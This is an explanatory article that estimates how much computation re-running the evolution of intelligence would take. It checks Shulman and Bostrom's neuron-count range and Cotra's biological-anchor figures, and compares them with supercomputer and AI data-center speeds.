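# How much computation would it take to re-run the evolution of intelligence?

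## What re-running evolution on a computer would mean

Biological evolution is the only process known to have produced human intelligence starting from nothing like it. Since the 1970s, several philosophers and computer scientists have argued that if an unplanned process could do this, engineers should be able to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The most literal version of the idea is to re-run evolution inside a computer, beginning with simple nervous systems and continuing until human-level intelligence appears. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) used a count of the animal kingdom's neurons to estimate that a one-year run would need 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated that all animal brains since the first neurons have performed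 about 10^41 operations in total. No existing computer comes near either estimate. Whether that matters to engineers depends on the argument the estimate is used in.

### Units

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying 3.7 by 0.25. FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures its speed. Shulman and Bostrom's range is a speed and Cotra's figure is an amount, so comparing them requires multiplying the range by about 3×10^7, the number of seconds in a year.

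An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and the exponent in 10^18 is the number of zeros after the one. The range from 10^31 to 10^44 spans thirteen orders of magnitude, or a factor of ten trillion. With uncertainty that large, an error of a factor of two or five makes little difference.

For a sense of what machines can do, the fastest computer on the TOP500 list in November 2026 was LineShine in Shenzhen, at 2.198 exaflops according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). That is about 2.2×10^18 FLOP/s. If eight billion people each did one sum per second without a break, they would need almost nine years to match one second of LineShine's work. The K computer in Japan, the fastest machine when Shulman and Bostrom were writing, ran at about 10^16 FLOP/s, a little over two orders of magnitude slower. In a year LineShine could perform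 about 7×10^25 FLOP. To get through 10^41 it would need some 1.4×10^15 years, roughly a hundred thousand times the age of the universe. (The ranking uses high-precision arithmetic. Chips for AI go faster by using coarser numbers, but nowhere near fast enough to change that picture.)

### One generation of an evolutionary algorithm

An evolutionary algorithm is a program that improves candidate solutions by repeated variation and selection. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (Hannun, 2021) lists the parts that a designer normally has to supply. An encoding turns a string of symbols (the genotype) into a working candidate, and a fitness function determines which candidates the program keeps and copies. The designer also sets the rules of reproduction, typically random mutation plus crossover, which splices two parents' strings.

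Suppose the candidates are a thousand simulated brains the size of a fruit fly's, each with a genotype of a million symbols. The program first varies the genotypes by changing a few symbols at random. It then tests them by growing a brain from each genotype, simulating an hour of that brain's life in some environment and recording how well it did. Next it selects by ranking the genotypes by score and discarding the lower half. It makes two copies of each surviving genotype, which brings the population back to a thousand, and the next generation begins.

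Changing and copying a million symbols takes a few million steps per brain, and ranking a thousand scores takes almost no computation. Testing the brains takes far more. A fruit fly has about 10^5 neurons, and by Shulman and Bostrom's figures even an extremely simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP for each second of simulated time. One brain therefore needs 10^8 FLOP/s, or 3.6×10^11 FLOP for its hour of life, which is roughly a hundred thousand times as much as all the other steps. Shulman and Bostrom note that the fitness function is typically the most computationally demanding part of any evolutionary algorithm. A search for intelligence makes it more demanding still, because a genotype does not contain a finished mind. The test plausibly has to include the brain's development and learning, and an animal that learns a great deal must live for a while before its score is informative.

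The total for a run is then a simple product:

total FLOP = generations × population × seconds per test × FLOP/s per brain

Simulating a million generations of the fruit-fly experiment would take 3.6×10^20 FLOP, which LineShine could complete in under three minutes at its benchmark speed. The published estimates are much larger because animal evolution involved far more animals over far more time. Shulman and Bostrom assume 10^19 insects alive at once, over a billion years.

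The total also depends on where the run begins. Hannun compares several starting points, the earliest of which is a simulated chemistry where self-replication has not yet appeared. An earlier start requires the designer to make fewer assumptions that could be wrong, but it probably needs much more computation, since much of the run would simulate behaviour of no interest. Shulman and Bostrom begin with nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old, because engineers have electrical power and do not need to reinvent the molecules that supply a cell with energy. A large part of natural selection may have gone into producing those molecules.

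### From Moravec to Chalmers

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) compared building a thinking machine to evolution. He proposed to program something like a child's mind and then educate it, and he expected to try many child machines before finding a good one. He wrote that the structure of the machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes to it correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment takes the place of natural selection. Turing hoped this process would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a mutation that would fix it.

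In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1978) used the parallel between biological evolution and human technology to argue that machine intelligence is feasible. He reasoned that both have to build up from smaller assemblies because the number of possible designs grows exponentially with the number of parts. Building anything that evolution has produced should therefore be "not an impossibly difficult task" for a designer. Moravec added that considerable intelligence had evolved more than once, in octopuses and squid, in birds and in mammals. He compared machine intelligence to heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people achieved it. Crude aeroplanes flew once engines were strong enough ("With enough power anything will fly"), and refinement followed.

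Moravec thought the computers of the day were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match human nervous systems, and that the gap could close in ten years. That estimate covers only the computing power needed to run a mind. He did not estimate the computation needed to find one by evolution, which is a separate and far larger quantity.

Moravec's emphasis on processing power drew immediate criticism. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a reply to a related paper of his, argued that there was no guarantee the AI ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence, even with a billion times the processing power. It also suggested that existing computers might already be enough, given good enough programs. If that is right, a count of operations has little bearing on when AGI arrives.

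The philosopher David Chalmers later gave the argument a compact form. As Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, has it, in slightly different words:

1. Evolution gave rise to human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution could do that, people can build AI of at least human level before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, such AI will exist before long.

"Before long" here means within centuries. Defeaters are anything that might keep people from using an ability they have, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. The argument depends almost entirely on the second premise. Chalmers supports it by pointing out that evolution works without intelligence or foresight, so people, who have both, should in principle be much faster. He also lists possible objections, such as that evolution needed a history too complex for anyone to duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck. To meet these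 objections, he adds to both premises that evolution did its work "mechanically and nonmiraculously". This makes the second premise easier to defend but gives anyone who thinks evolution needed enormous luck a reason to reject the first. The argument doesn't specify an amount of computation, and Chalmers held that the main bottleneck was software and that hardware trends were a poor guide to timing.

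### Two arguments that share a beginning

Shulman and Bostrom saw that this kind of reasoning conflates two arguments, which share their first two premises but then differ. The first premise is that evolution produced human intelligence. The second is that if evolution did so, doing so was "non-hard" for evolutionary processes. By non-hard they mean, roughly, that a smooth path of small improvements leads from primitive nervous systems to human-level brains, so that most planets with life would produce such brains. If Earth was merely lucky, the second premise is false.

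The next step in the *argument from problem difficulty* is that a task that was non-hard for blind evolution cannot be extremely difficult for engineers, so they will probably manage it before too long, by whatever method they like. Shulman and Bostrom object that this step needs a reason to think human ingenuity will match what evolution did, and that evolution itself cannot provide one. Unlimited confidence in engineers does not fix the argument, because engineers that good would solve the problem even if it had been extremely hard for evolution, which would make the appeal to evolution unnecessary.

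The *argument from evolutionary algorithms* is more specific. It adds the premise that computers will soon be fast enough to recreate, on a human timescale, the cumulative optimisation power that natural selection applied in the human past. If so, engineers could repeat the search and expect comparable results, including human-level intelligence. This argument therefore needs an estimate of how fast the computers must be.

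The argument from problem difficulty does not depend on re-running evolution. Its only assumption about hardware is that the finished algorithm will run on a practical machine. A very large estimate for the re-run therefore weakens the argument from evolutionary algorithms but not the argument from problem difficulty, because engineers may have methods that need less computation than re-running evolution. A small estimate would help both arguments, since a feasible re-run would be a method engineers could use.

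In Egan's short story *Crystal Nights* (2008), a billionaire who does not want to wait three billion years sets out to evolve human-level AI on an extraordinarily fast processor.

### What a single figure can mean

Even within the argument from evolutionary algorithms, a number such as 10^41 FLOP can mean three different things. It may be a *tally* of the computation brains did in the past. It may be the computation needed for a *re-run* that produces intelligence again. Or it may be an *upper limit* on the computation engineers need, on the reasoning that they could always re-run evolution if they found no method that required less.

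*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) describes an experiment small enough that all its computation can be counted. It followed populations of self-copying computer programs in a system called Avida. Each population started as 3,600 identical programs of 50 instructions, which could copy themselves and do nothing else. Each instruction had a 0.25 percent chance of changing when copied, and occasionally a copy gained or lost an instruction. A program that performed one of nine logic functions received extra processing time, so it copied itself sooner. Each new program replaced a neighbour or its own parent. The largest reward was for the most complex function, EQU, which compares two strings of 32 bits and marks the positions where they agree.

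Of 50 populations run under identical conditions, 23 evolved EQU. On average, a population produced about 12 million different genotypes in the process, out of more than 10^70 possible ones.

The count of 12 million genotypes is correct, but it underestimates how many a re-run would take, because fewer than half of the runs succeeded. Someone who wanted to evolve EQU from the same set-up should expect to need a little over two runs, or about 27 million genotypes. An observer who knew only about a population that had succeeded could not tell that 12 million was too low.

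As an upper limit, the figure of 12 million genotypes can be far too high or too low. Lenski and colleagues also wrote a program for EQU by hand, in 19 instructions, with no evolutionary search. By that comparison, 12 million was a valid limit but too high to be useful, though the handwritten program does not copy itself and nobody counted the computation in the programmers' heads. Lenski and colleagues then ran 50 more populations in which EQU earned a reward but the eight simpler functions did not. These populations tested about 21 million genotypes each, or over a billion in all, and none evolved EQU. Without the intermediate rewards, then, even a search nearly ninety times larger than the supposed limit failed.

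The history of flight resembles the hand-written program. Engineers did not have to repeat the evolution of birds to build aeroplanes, so a count of birds would have been little help in forecasting the aeroplane. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* imagines an objector who points out that birds took evolution billions of generations of billions of individuals, and who suggests that engineers might likewise have to crash generations of flying machines. The essay argues that the power-to-weight ratio of engines was a sound basis for predicting when aeroplanes would fly.

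The published estimates for intelligence do not always distinguish these meanings. Shulman and Bostrom derive their range as the speed a computer would need to simulate the neurons, which makes it the requirement for a re-run. A page later they describe the same range as pertaining to the neural computations performed in the evolutionary past, which makes it a count of what evolution did. The two are equal only if the simulation uses as much computation on each brain as the count assumes and none on anything else. Evolution took place in an existing physical world, but a re-run has to compute whatever bodies and surroundings its test requires. However, Shulman and Bostrom think an adequate test might judge an organism in far fewer operations than its brain would perform over a natural lifetime. The count can therefore be lower or higher than the computation a re-run would need, and it is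 an upper limit for engineers only if we also assume that the re-run would work.

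## Shulman and Bostrom's count of neurons

The range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s comes from multiplying the number of neurons alive at any one time by the number of years of evolution and the computation needed to simulate one neuron. Shulman and Bostrom's calculation takes up about a page and uses mostly round numbers, so it is easy to redo. Their inputs reproduce the top of the range, but they give about 10^34 FLOP/s for the bottom, a thousand times more than the 10^31 in the paper.

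### Where the count begins

Starting with nervous systems excludes nearly all organisms from the count. Some 4 to 6×10^30 prokaryotes (bacteria and other cells without a nucleus) are alive today, compared with about 10^19 insects and fewer than 10^10 people. Leaving out the microbes cuts the population by more than eleven orders of magnitude. It also shortens the period to re-run from life's full history of at least 3.5 billion years to less than one billion.

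Shulman and Bostrom credit this reasoning to Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who used it in 2008 to argue that people could repeat evolution's progress with far less computation than nature had. They also note an objection from the computer scientist Eric Baum, but add nothing to their total for it. Baum argued in *What is Thought?* (2004) that some developments relevant to AI came before nervous systems, because the organisation of the genome is itself a valuable representation for an evolutionary search. The designer of an evolutionary algorithm has to supply an encoding, and if it is poor, most small mutations produce an animal that doesn't work instead of a slightly different one that does. Natural genomes had perhaps three billion years to improve in this respect before the first neuron, and a re-run that begins with neurons gets the benefit only if engineers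 can design an encoding about as good.

### Why neurons and not creatures

Baum also tried the most obvious alternative, counting creatures. He estimated, very roughly, that between 10^30 and 10^40 have lived on Earth, and used the figure to argue that evolution could not have found its genomes by brute force. DNA has four letters, so 10^40 creatures would be enough to try every sequence of about 66 letters once, but even a bacterium's genome usually has a million letters or more. Selection must therefore have exploited some regularity among the genomes that work.

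A count of creatures is the right measure for that argument, because each creature is one trial. It's a poor guide to how much hardware is needed, because a bacterium and an elephant both count as one. Since nearly all the computation goes into testing brains, the total depends on how many neurons the computer has to run and for how long. If every neuron takes the same amount of computation, it makes no difference whether a million of them belong to one honeybee or to ten fruit flies. Lifespans and the number of generations don't matter either, since a short-lived animal is replaced by another. The total running time for all neurons is the number alive at a typical moment multiplied by the elapsed time.

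Other estimates count operations across all of life, and *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (Yampolskiy, 2018) collects several. One, from Mahoney, assumes 10^31 cells, each with 10^6 base pairs of DNA copied about once every 10^6 seconds. That gives 10^48 copying operations in three billion years, or nearer 10^50 counting the production of RNA and proteins. Another has all the DNA on Earth being read at about 10^39 letters per second, which gives 10^56 over the same period. This is certainly too high because it assumes that all DNA is active at once, and the biologists who proposed it say that nobody knows the real fraction. Even a reliable total would be hard to use, because copying a letter of DNA is not an arithmetic step and most of the copying went into keeping microbes alive.

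### How many neurons

Shulman and Bostrom base their count on insects, which make up most of the animal biomass on land (ants alone account for perhaps 15 to 20 percent). Their figure of 10^19 insects goes back to a 1952 estimate by Sabrosky. A honeybee has just under a million neurons, an ant about 250,000 and a fruit fly 100,000, while most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. Shulman and Bostrom assume that every insect has as many neurons as a fruit fly, for a total of 10^24, and say this errs on the high side. If the average were 3,000 neurons, the total would be about thirty times smaller.

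They then multiply by ten to include all other animals with brains, from copepods (tiny aquatic crustaceans) to birds and mammals, and reach 10^25 neurons. Before farming, there were fewer than 10 million humans, with fewer than 10^11 neurons each. Together they had fewer than 10^18 neurons, less than one in ten million of the total.

The calculation assumes that all 10^25 neurons run for a billion years, which is longer than nervous systems have existed and more than twice as long as insects have. Nearly all the computation also goes to simulating animals that are not our ancestors. This may be justified, because a blind search cannot be limited in advance to the lineage that will lead to intelligence, and our ancestors had to eat, avoid and compete with other animals. But nobody has shown that a re-run would need 10^19 insects, and a smaller population would lower every figure that follows.

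### The computation per neuron

The computation needed to simulate a neuron is the only input for which Shulman and Bostrom give a range. Their estimates span about ten orders of magnitude, depending on how much of the cell's behaviour the simulation reproduces.

An extremely simple model keeps track of one or two quantities, typically a voltage that builds up as signals arrive and sets off a pulse when it passes a threshold. This is the kind that costs about 1,000 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, named after the physiologists who worked it out on the nerve fibres of squid, describes how the pulse arises. It has four linked equations, one for the voltage across the cell's membrane and three for the opening and closing of the channels that let sodium and potassium through. A computer has to solve them again at every small step of time, and the cost is 1.2 million FLOP/s. (120 operations,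 repeated 10,000 times a second, would give that figure.)

Both models treat the neuron as a single point. A multi-compartment model divides the neuron's branching fibres into many short segments, each with its own voltage, which adds three to four orders of magnitude to the computation. A model that represents whole systems of neurons without following each cell can use two to three orders of magnitude less computation than the simple model, or between 1 and 10 FLOP/s per neuron.

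At the low extreme of 1 FLOP/s per neuron, simulating a human brain of 10^11 neurons in real time would take 10^11 FLOP/s, which is less than a phone's graphics chip can deliver. With the most detailed model, it would take about 10^21 FLOP/s, more than five hundred times the speed of LineShine.

Shulman and Bostrom don't choose between the models. They remark elsewhere in the paper that computer models of single neurons predict real ones impressively well but might still miss something subtle that matters. A re-run may not need such accuracy, though, because simulated units could produce intelligence together without behaving like biological cells. This favours the models that need less computation, but it doesn't show how little each unit can use before intelligence can no longer evolve.

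### Multiplying it out

To fit a billion years into one, the computer must run 10^9 times faster than life. The speed it needs is therefore

10^25 neurons × 10^9 × FLOP/s per neuron = 10^34 × FLOP/s per neuron

The last column of the table multiplies this speed by the seconds in a year to give a total.

| Model of the neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed for a one-year run (FLOP/s) | Total (FLOP) |
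|---|---|---|---|
| Systems of neurons, abstracted | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3×10^41 to 3×10^42 |
| Extremely simple neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3×10^44 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1.2×10^6 | 1.2×10^40 | 4×10^47 |
| Multi-compartment | 1.2×10^9 to 1.2×10^10 | 1.2×10^43 to 1.2×10^44 | 4×10^50 to 4×10^51 |

The bottom row reaches the printed 10^44. No row is as low as 10^31, which would require a model that uses a thousandth of a FLOP per second for each neuron, or one arithmetic step every 17 minutes.

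The low end of 10^31 looks like a slip, and there are at least two possible explanations, both guesses. The number of neurons multiplied by the speed-up is 10^34, before counting the computation each neuron needs. The paper may have subtracted three orders of magnitude for the abstract models without first adding three for the simple model they start from, which gives exactly 10^31. Alternatively, the low end may assume about a thousand neurons per insect and make no allowance for other animals, which also gives 10^31 at 1 FLOP/s per neuron, but the paper explicitly gives the range for 10^25 neurons.

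Bostrom reprinted the calculation in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) with the same inputs and range, and did not explain the low end. Yampolskiy quoted the passage in full in 2018 without comment. He used it to support his view that a shortage of computation is the most likely reason nobody evolves serious software from scratch.

The mistake doesn't undermine the conclusion, because it made the task look easier than the inputs imply, but it does affect comparisons with other estimates. The corrected low end is a total of about 3×10^41 FLOP, close to the 10^41 that *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) gives for Cotra's evolution anchor. The printed low end would be a total of 3×10^38 FLOP, more than two orders of magnitude below that anchor.

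The totals are also easier to reason about than the speeds, because the speeds depend on an arbitrary one-year deadline. Allowing ten years would cut the required speed to a tenth without changing the total.

In KatjaGrace's online discussion *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014), a reader of the book posting as leplen objected that the estimate includes only the neurons and omits the fitness function, which leplen thought would take the most computation. The objection is partly right. The estimate does include running the brains, which is a large part of testing fitness. But its figure for computation per neuron covers only running a neuron that already exists, so it leaves out growing each brain from its genotype and simulating the bodies and surroundings.

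### A century of Moore's law

Shulman and Bostrom compared their range with the K computer's 10^16 FLOP/s. Ordinary computers had been gaining an order of magnitude about every 6.7 years, or doubling every two years, the pace usually called Moore's law. They concluded that even a century of growth at this pace would not close the gap.

At 6.7 years per order of magnitude, a century of growth would raise the K computer's speed by just under fifteen orders, to about 8×10^30 FLOP/s. Reaching the printed low estimate would take a few months more. The corrected low estimate of 10^34 FLOP/s is eighteen orders of magnitude above the K computer's 10^16 and would take 120 years to reach. The simple neuron model would take about 140 years and the most detailed one nearly 190.

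So far supercomputers have improved at about the expected rate. Fifteen years at that rate should multiply speed by about 170, and LineShine is a little over 200 times as fast as the K computer was. TOP500 (2026) lists LineShine as new in June and more than 20 percent faster than the second machine. The least demanding version of the re-run would still need a computer almost sixteen orders of magnitude faster than LineShine, which would take about 105 years at the same rate. That rate may not last, because only 27 of the 500 systems on the November list were new, which Xinhua reports as the lowest turnover in the list's history.

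The largest AI data centers are faster, at least on the coarser arithmetic that AI uses, and are growing much more quickly. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. By June 2025 it had reached the equivalent of 300,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips. Epoch's *Largest AI Data Center* rates an H100 at 1,979 teraFLOP/s (about 2×10^15 FLOP/s) in 8-bit arithmetic, so that site could perform about 6×10^20 FLOP/s. At that rate of growth, the record would reach roughly 3×10^21 FLOP/s by November 2026, more than a thousand times LineShine's speed.

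This is much as Shulman and Bostrom expected. They wrote that more hardware, specialised hardware or longer runs could contribute "only a few more orders of magnitude", and AI data centers have contributed about three. Even with each data center running at 3×10^21 FLOP/s, the least demanding re-run in the table would need about three trillion of them working for a year. Much of the recent growth has come from building bigger data centers, which can't continue for long on this scale. The biggest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) can already draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average.

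A large budget wouldn't close the gap either. In KatjaGrace's discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano supposed that a successful re-run might be worth about $500 billion. He estimated that this would buy about ten thousand very large supercomputers for a year, or 10^20 FLOP/s in all. He rounded Bostrom's range to between 10^30 and 10^40, which gave a shortfall of ten to twenty orders of magnitude. After 35 years, it would shrink to between five and fifteen if hardware kept improving at the same rate, which he doubted. With the corrected range, the starting shortfall is fourteen to twenty-four orders of magnitude. Christiano was interested in the chance that the best guess is badly wrong. He thought even a 10 percent probability that the project would become affordable within twenty years would be extremely interesting.

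### The verdict

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that matching evolution's neurons by straightforward simulation is "severely out of reach". The argument from evolutionary algorithms therefore depends on a search much more efficient than natural selection, with savings of perhaps as many as thirty orders of magnitude. The figure of thirty is rounded up from the gap of twenty-eight between the top of their range and the K computer. At the low end of the table, the savings needed are eighteen orders of magnitude.

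Shulman and Bostrom expect that engineers could greatly reduce the computation required, because natural selection was not directed at intelligence and most of what it did was unnecessary for producing it. They don't know how large the reduction would be, and write that it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. With a reduction of 25 orders of magnitude, the K computer could have run every model in the table up to Hodgkin–Huxley. With a reduction of 10, it could not have run even the least demanding one. These comparisons also assume that one run would be enough.

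Shulman and Bostrom end the paper doubting that the requirement could fall far enough, and they fall back on the argument from problem difficulty. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the same numbers and called the result "disappointingly indeterminate". The later wording fits better, because the possible savings run from 5 to 25 orders of magnitude and the gap is 18 to 28. Those ranges give little reason to expect that a re-run will become feasible, and not much more reason to rule it out.

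## Cotra's evolution anchor

Shulman and Bostrom compared the computation needed for a re-run with what a century of hardware improvement could supply. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) used a similar count of animal computation as one of several guesses in a forecast of when transformative AI might arrive. Transformative AI here means AI that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), treated computation as the main obstacle to building it, and so forecast the year in which a single project could first afford to train a transformative model.

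To find that year, Cotra needed to know how much computation projects would be able to buy and how much it would take to train a transformative model. Cotra could roughly project the first from trends in prices and spending. The second was much harder to estimate, because in 2020 nobody had trained anything close to such a model. Cotra made six estimates of it, each tied to a biological quantity, and called them biological anchors.

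Cotra gives each anchor a median and a weight. If the anchor is right, the true requirement is equally likely to be above or below the median. The weight is Cotra's probability that the anchor is right. The medians assume the algorithms of 2020 and a few years of work to apply them.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training resembles one human upbringing, done less efficiently | 10^28 | 5% |
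| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-like network learns from examples lasting seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | The model has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3×10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Examples last from 17 minutes to about 12 days | 3×10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Examples last from about 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
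| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of the six | Training takes more than the evolution anchor predicts | no estimate | 10% |

Cotra gave most of the probability to the three neural-network anchors. They assume a model that uses about ten times as much computation as a human brain and has about 3×10^14 parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. Cotra extrapolated from existing networks to estimate how many examples such a model would need. The anchors differ in how much experience they assume it takes to tell whether a change improved the model, which might be a second for recognising a cat and years for running a company. Cotra named this as the biggest source of uncertainty.

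### The speed of a human brain

Every anchor except evolution starts from an estimate of how much computation it takes to match a human brain. Cotra's central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s comes from Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's with a background in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods. He gave most weight to a method that adds up the computation needed to reproduce the signals between brain cells.

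Carlsmith's summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), starts with the brain's roughly 10^11 neurons, which are joined by 10^14 to 10^15 connections called synapses. If each neuron sends out 0.1 to 1 pulses per second, synapses receive 10^13 to 10^15 pulses per second in total. A simple model needs about one FLOP to calculate the effect of each pulse at a synapse, but Carlsmith allowed up to 100 in case the real process is more complicated, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

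A simulation must also compute when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allowed 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this, which comes to the same 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain. He thought learning would probably fit within that range too, and the brain's slower chemical signals would add little.

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. He put the chance that the task needs more than 10^21 FLOP/s at less than 10 percent. Other methods left him less confident in any narrow range. For example, scaling up from neural networks that imitate the retina gave an estimate of 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

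These are estimates of how much computation would be enough. Carlsmith compared the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge before building a new one. The count shows how many bricks are enough, but a better design might use far fewer.

### One upbringing, or a genome's worth of parameters

For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied 10^15 FLOP/s by a billion seconds, or about 32 years, to get 10^24 FLOP. That was only ten times what DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II.

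Cotra doubted that engineers could match a child's learning and raised the figure by about three orders of magnitude, to 10^27. AI models of the time needed far more experience than people do. The language model GPT-3 was trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar had played for 10,000 lifetimes. Human products also tend to cost three to five orders of magnitude more to manufacture than their natural counterparts. A baby may also start with knowledge from evolution, such as a rough sense of faces or of how objects behave.

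Cotra called the choice of three orders of magnitude somewhat arbitrary. She then argued that if 10^23 to 10^27 FLOP were enough, some company would probably have paid for it already, since AlphaStar had cost only about $1 million to train. She therefore gave those low amounts less weight, which raised the median to 10^28 FLOP.

The genome anchor comes closer to a re-run of evolution. Natural selection searched through genomes that could grow into brains, not directly through all possible brains, and a human genome holds only about 750 megabytes of information. Cotra therefore gave the model 7.5×10^8 parameters, about 400,000 times fewer than in the neural-network anchors. Running it would still take the same amount of computation as in those anchors, 10^16 FLOP for each second of experience.

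Each training example in this anchor is something like a life, lasting about five years on average. One life would take 1.6×10^24 FLOP, so the median of 3×10^33 FLOP is enough for about two billion lives, or between two and three per parameter.

That is very few lives compared with the number lived in the history of animals. The saving in computation comes from the search method. As Epoch AI points out, the genome anchor assumes that engineers can use gradients, which show how to adjust each parameter to improve the result, whereas mutations occur regardless of whether they help. The evolution anchor is about thirty million times higher than the genome anchor, so the estimate depends heavily on whether gradients would work for this kind of search.

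Cotra was sceptical that they would. The networks of 2020 performed between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter at each step, while a genome-like model, which nobody knew how to build, would have to perform millions.

Cotra also applied the same reasoning to a mouse, which has a genome about as large as ours. A model with 7.5×10^8 parameters, running at 10^11 FLOP/s and learning from one-hour examples, would have cost about $2.25 million to train. If the genome anchor were right, someone should have been able to build a model that picks up a new game in minutes, but attempts had failed.

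### Deriving 10^41

The evolution anchor assumes that engineers' methods are no more efficient than natural selection. Training would in effect start from something as primitive as a few dozen randomly connected nerve cells and take about as much computation as all animal brains have performed since nervous systems were that simple. Cotra estimated this total by multiplying the length of that period by the combined rate of computation in animal brains at a typical moment.

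Nearly all animals have neurons, so the first nervous systems probably appeared around the time animals split from other complex life. The TimeTree database dates that split to about 600 million years ago. That is 1.9×10^16 seconds, though Cotra used 10^16.

For the computation at a typical moment, she looked at nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms. Between 10^20 and 10^22 of them are alive today, and she took the middle value of 10^21. The best-studied species, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 synapses. Cotra assumed that each worm performs about 10^4 FLOP/s, a little over one operation per synapse per second. The total is then

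10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP

Nematodes account for most of the computation in the evolution anchor. By these figures, a human brain does as much computation as a hundred billion nematodes, but there are more than a hundred billion nematodes for every living person. Today's seven or eight billion people therefore perform about 7×10^24 FLOP/s in total, less than the nematodes' 10^25.

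The human population was far smaller for most of its history. Ten million people, more than were alive before farming, would have performed 10^22 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the worms' total. Cotra thought animals with tiny nervous systems had probably been about as numerous throughout as they are today.

Cotra called the nematode-like creature the "average ancestor", which is a little misleading because the sum covers every animal alive at a given time, and most of them left no human descendants. The 2012 count also includes such animals, and the same justification applies.

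More seriously, insects may be too numerous to ignore. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) agrees with Cotra in treating all animals other than nematodes as a rounding error. The nematode *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, so Cotra's figure is about 33 FLOP/s per neuron. At that rate, 10^19 insects with brains the size of a fruit fly's would perform 3×10^25 FLOP/s, three times as much as the nematodes. If the average insect has only 3,000 neurons, insects would contribute a tenth as much as the nematodes. The nematodes therefore dominate only if most insects have very small brains, which seems likely, but Cotra doesn't check this.

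### Changing one input at a time

The table changes one input at a time and keeps Cotra's values for the others.

| Change | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | 10^41 |
| 600 million years, without rounding down | 2×10^41 |
| One billion years | 3×10^41 |
| 10^20 nematodes | 10^40 |
| 10^22 nematodes | 10^42 |
| 10^19 insects with fruit-fly-sized brains added | 4×10^41 |
| A hundredth of the computation per worm | 10^39 |
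| A hundred times the computation per worm | 10^43 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model for each of a worm's 300 neurons | 4×10^45 |

The assumed length of time has little effect on the result. No plausible value is ten times longer, and using a billion years instead of 600 million would less than double the result. The number of worms could change it by an order of magnitude in either direction.

The computation per worm affects the total most. Carlsmith's range for the human brain extends a factor of 100 below and above his central figure. If his method is off by that much for people, it could be off by as much for worms, whose neurons he was not trying to model. Using the Hodgkin–Huxley model would raise the total by more than four orders of magnitude.

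An error in the estimate for large brains alone would have a negligible effect. If the human figure were 10^17 FLOP/s instead of 10^15, ten million people would still perform only a tenth as much computation per second as the worms, and people have existed for a tiny part of the 600 million years. The evolution anchor is therefore much less sensitive to the human brain estimate than the other five anchors are.

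Errors in the inputs can also add up. Combining the smallest population with the least computation per worm gives 10^38 FLOP, while combining the largest population, a billion years and the Hodgkin–Huxley model gives about 10^47. Reasonable inputs could therefore have put the estimate of 10^41 anywhere in this range of nine orders of magnitude.

### The 2012 and 2020 figures compared

With an extremely simple model of the neuron, Shulman and Bostrom's inputs give a total of 3×10^44 FLOP. That is about 3,000 times Cotra's total, and three differences account for the gap:

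- Shulman and Bostrom have 10^25 neurons alive at once. Cotra's 10^21 worms have about 3×10^23, or some thirty times fewer.
- Their simple neuron uses 1,000 FLOP/s, compared with about 33 in a nematode by Cotra's figures. That is another factor of thirty.
- Their billion years contain about three times as many seconds as Cotra's rounded 10^16.

The difference in neuron counts may not be a real disagreement. If Shulman and Bostrom had assumed an average of 3,000 neurons per insect instead of a fruit fly's 100,000, their total would also have been 3×10^23, although most of those neurons would have belonged to insects and crustaceans instead of worms.

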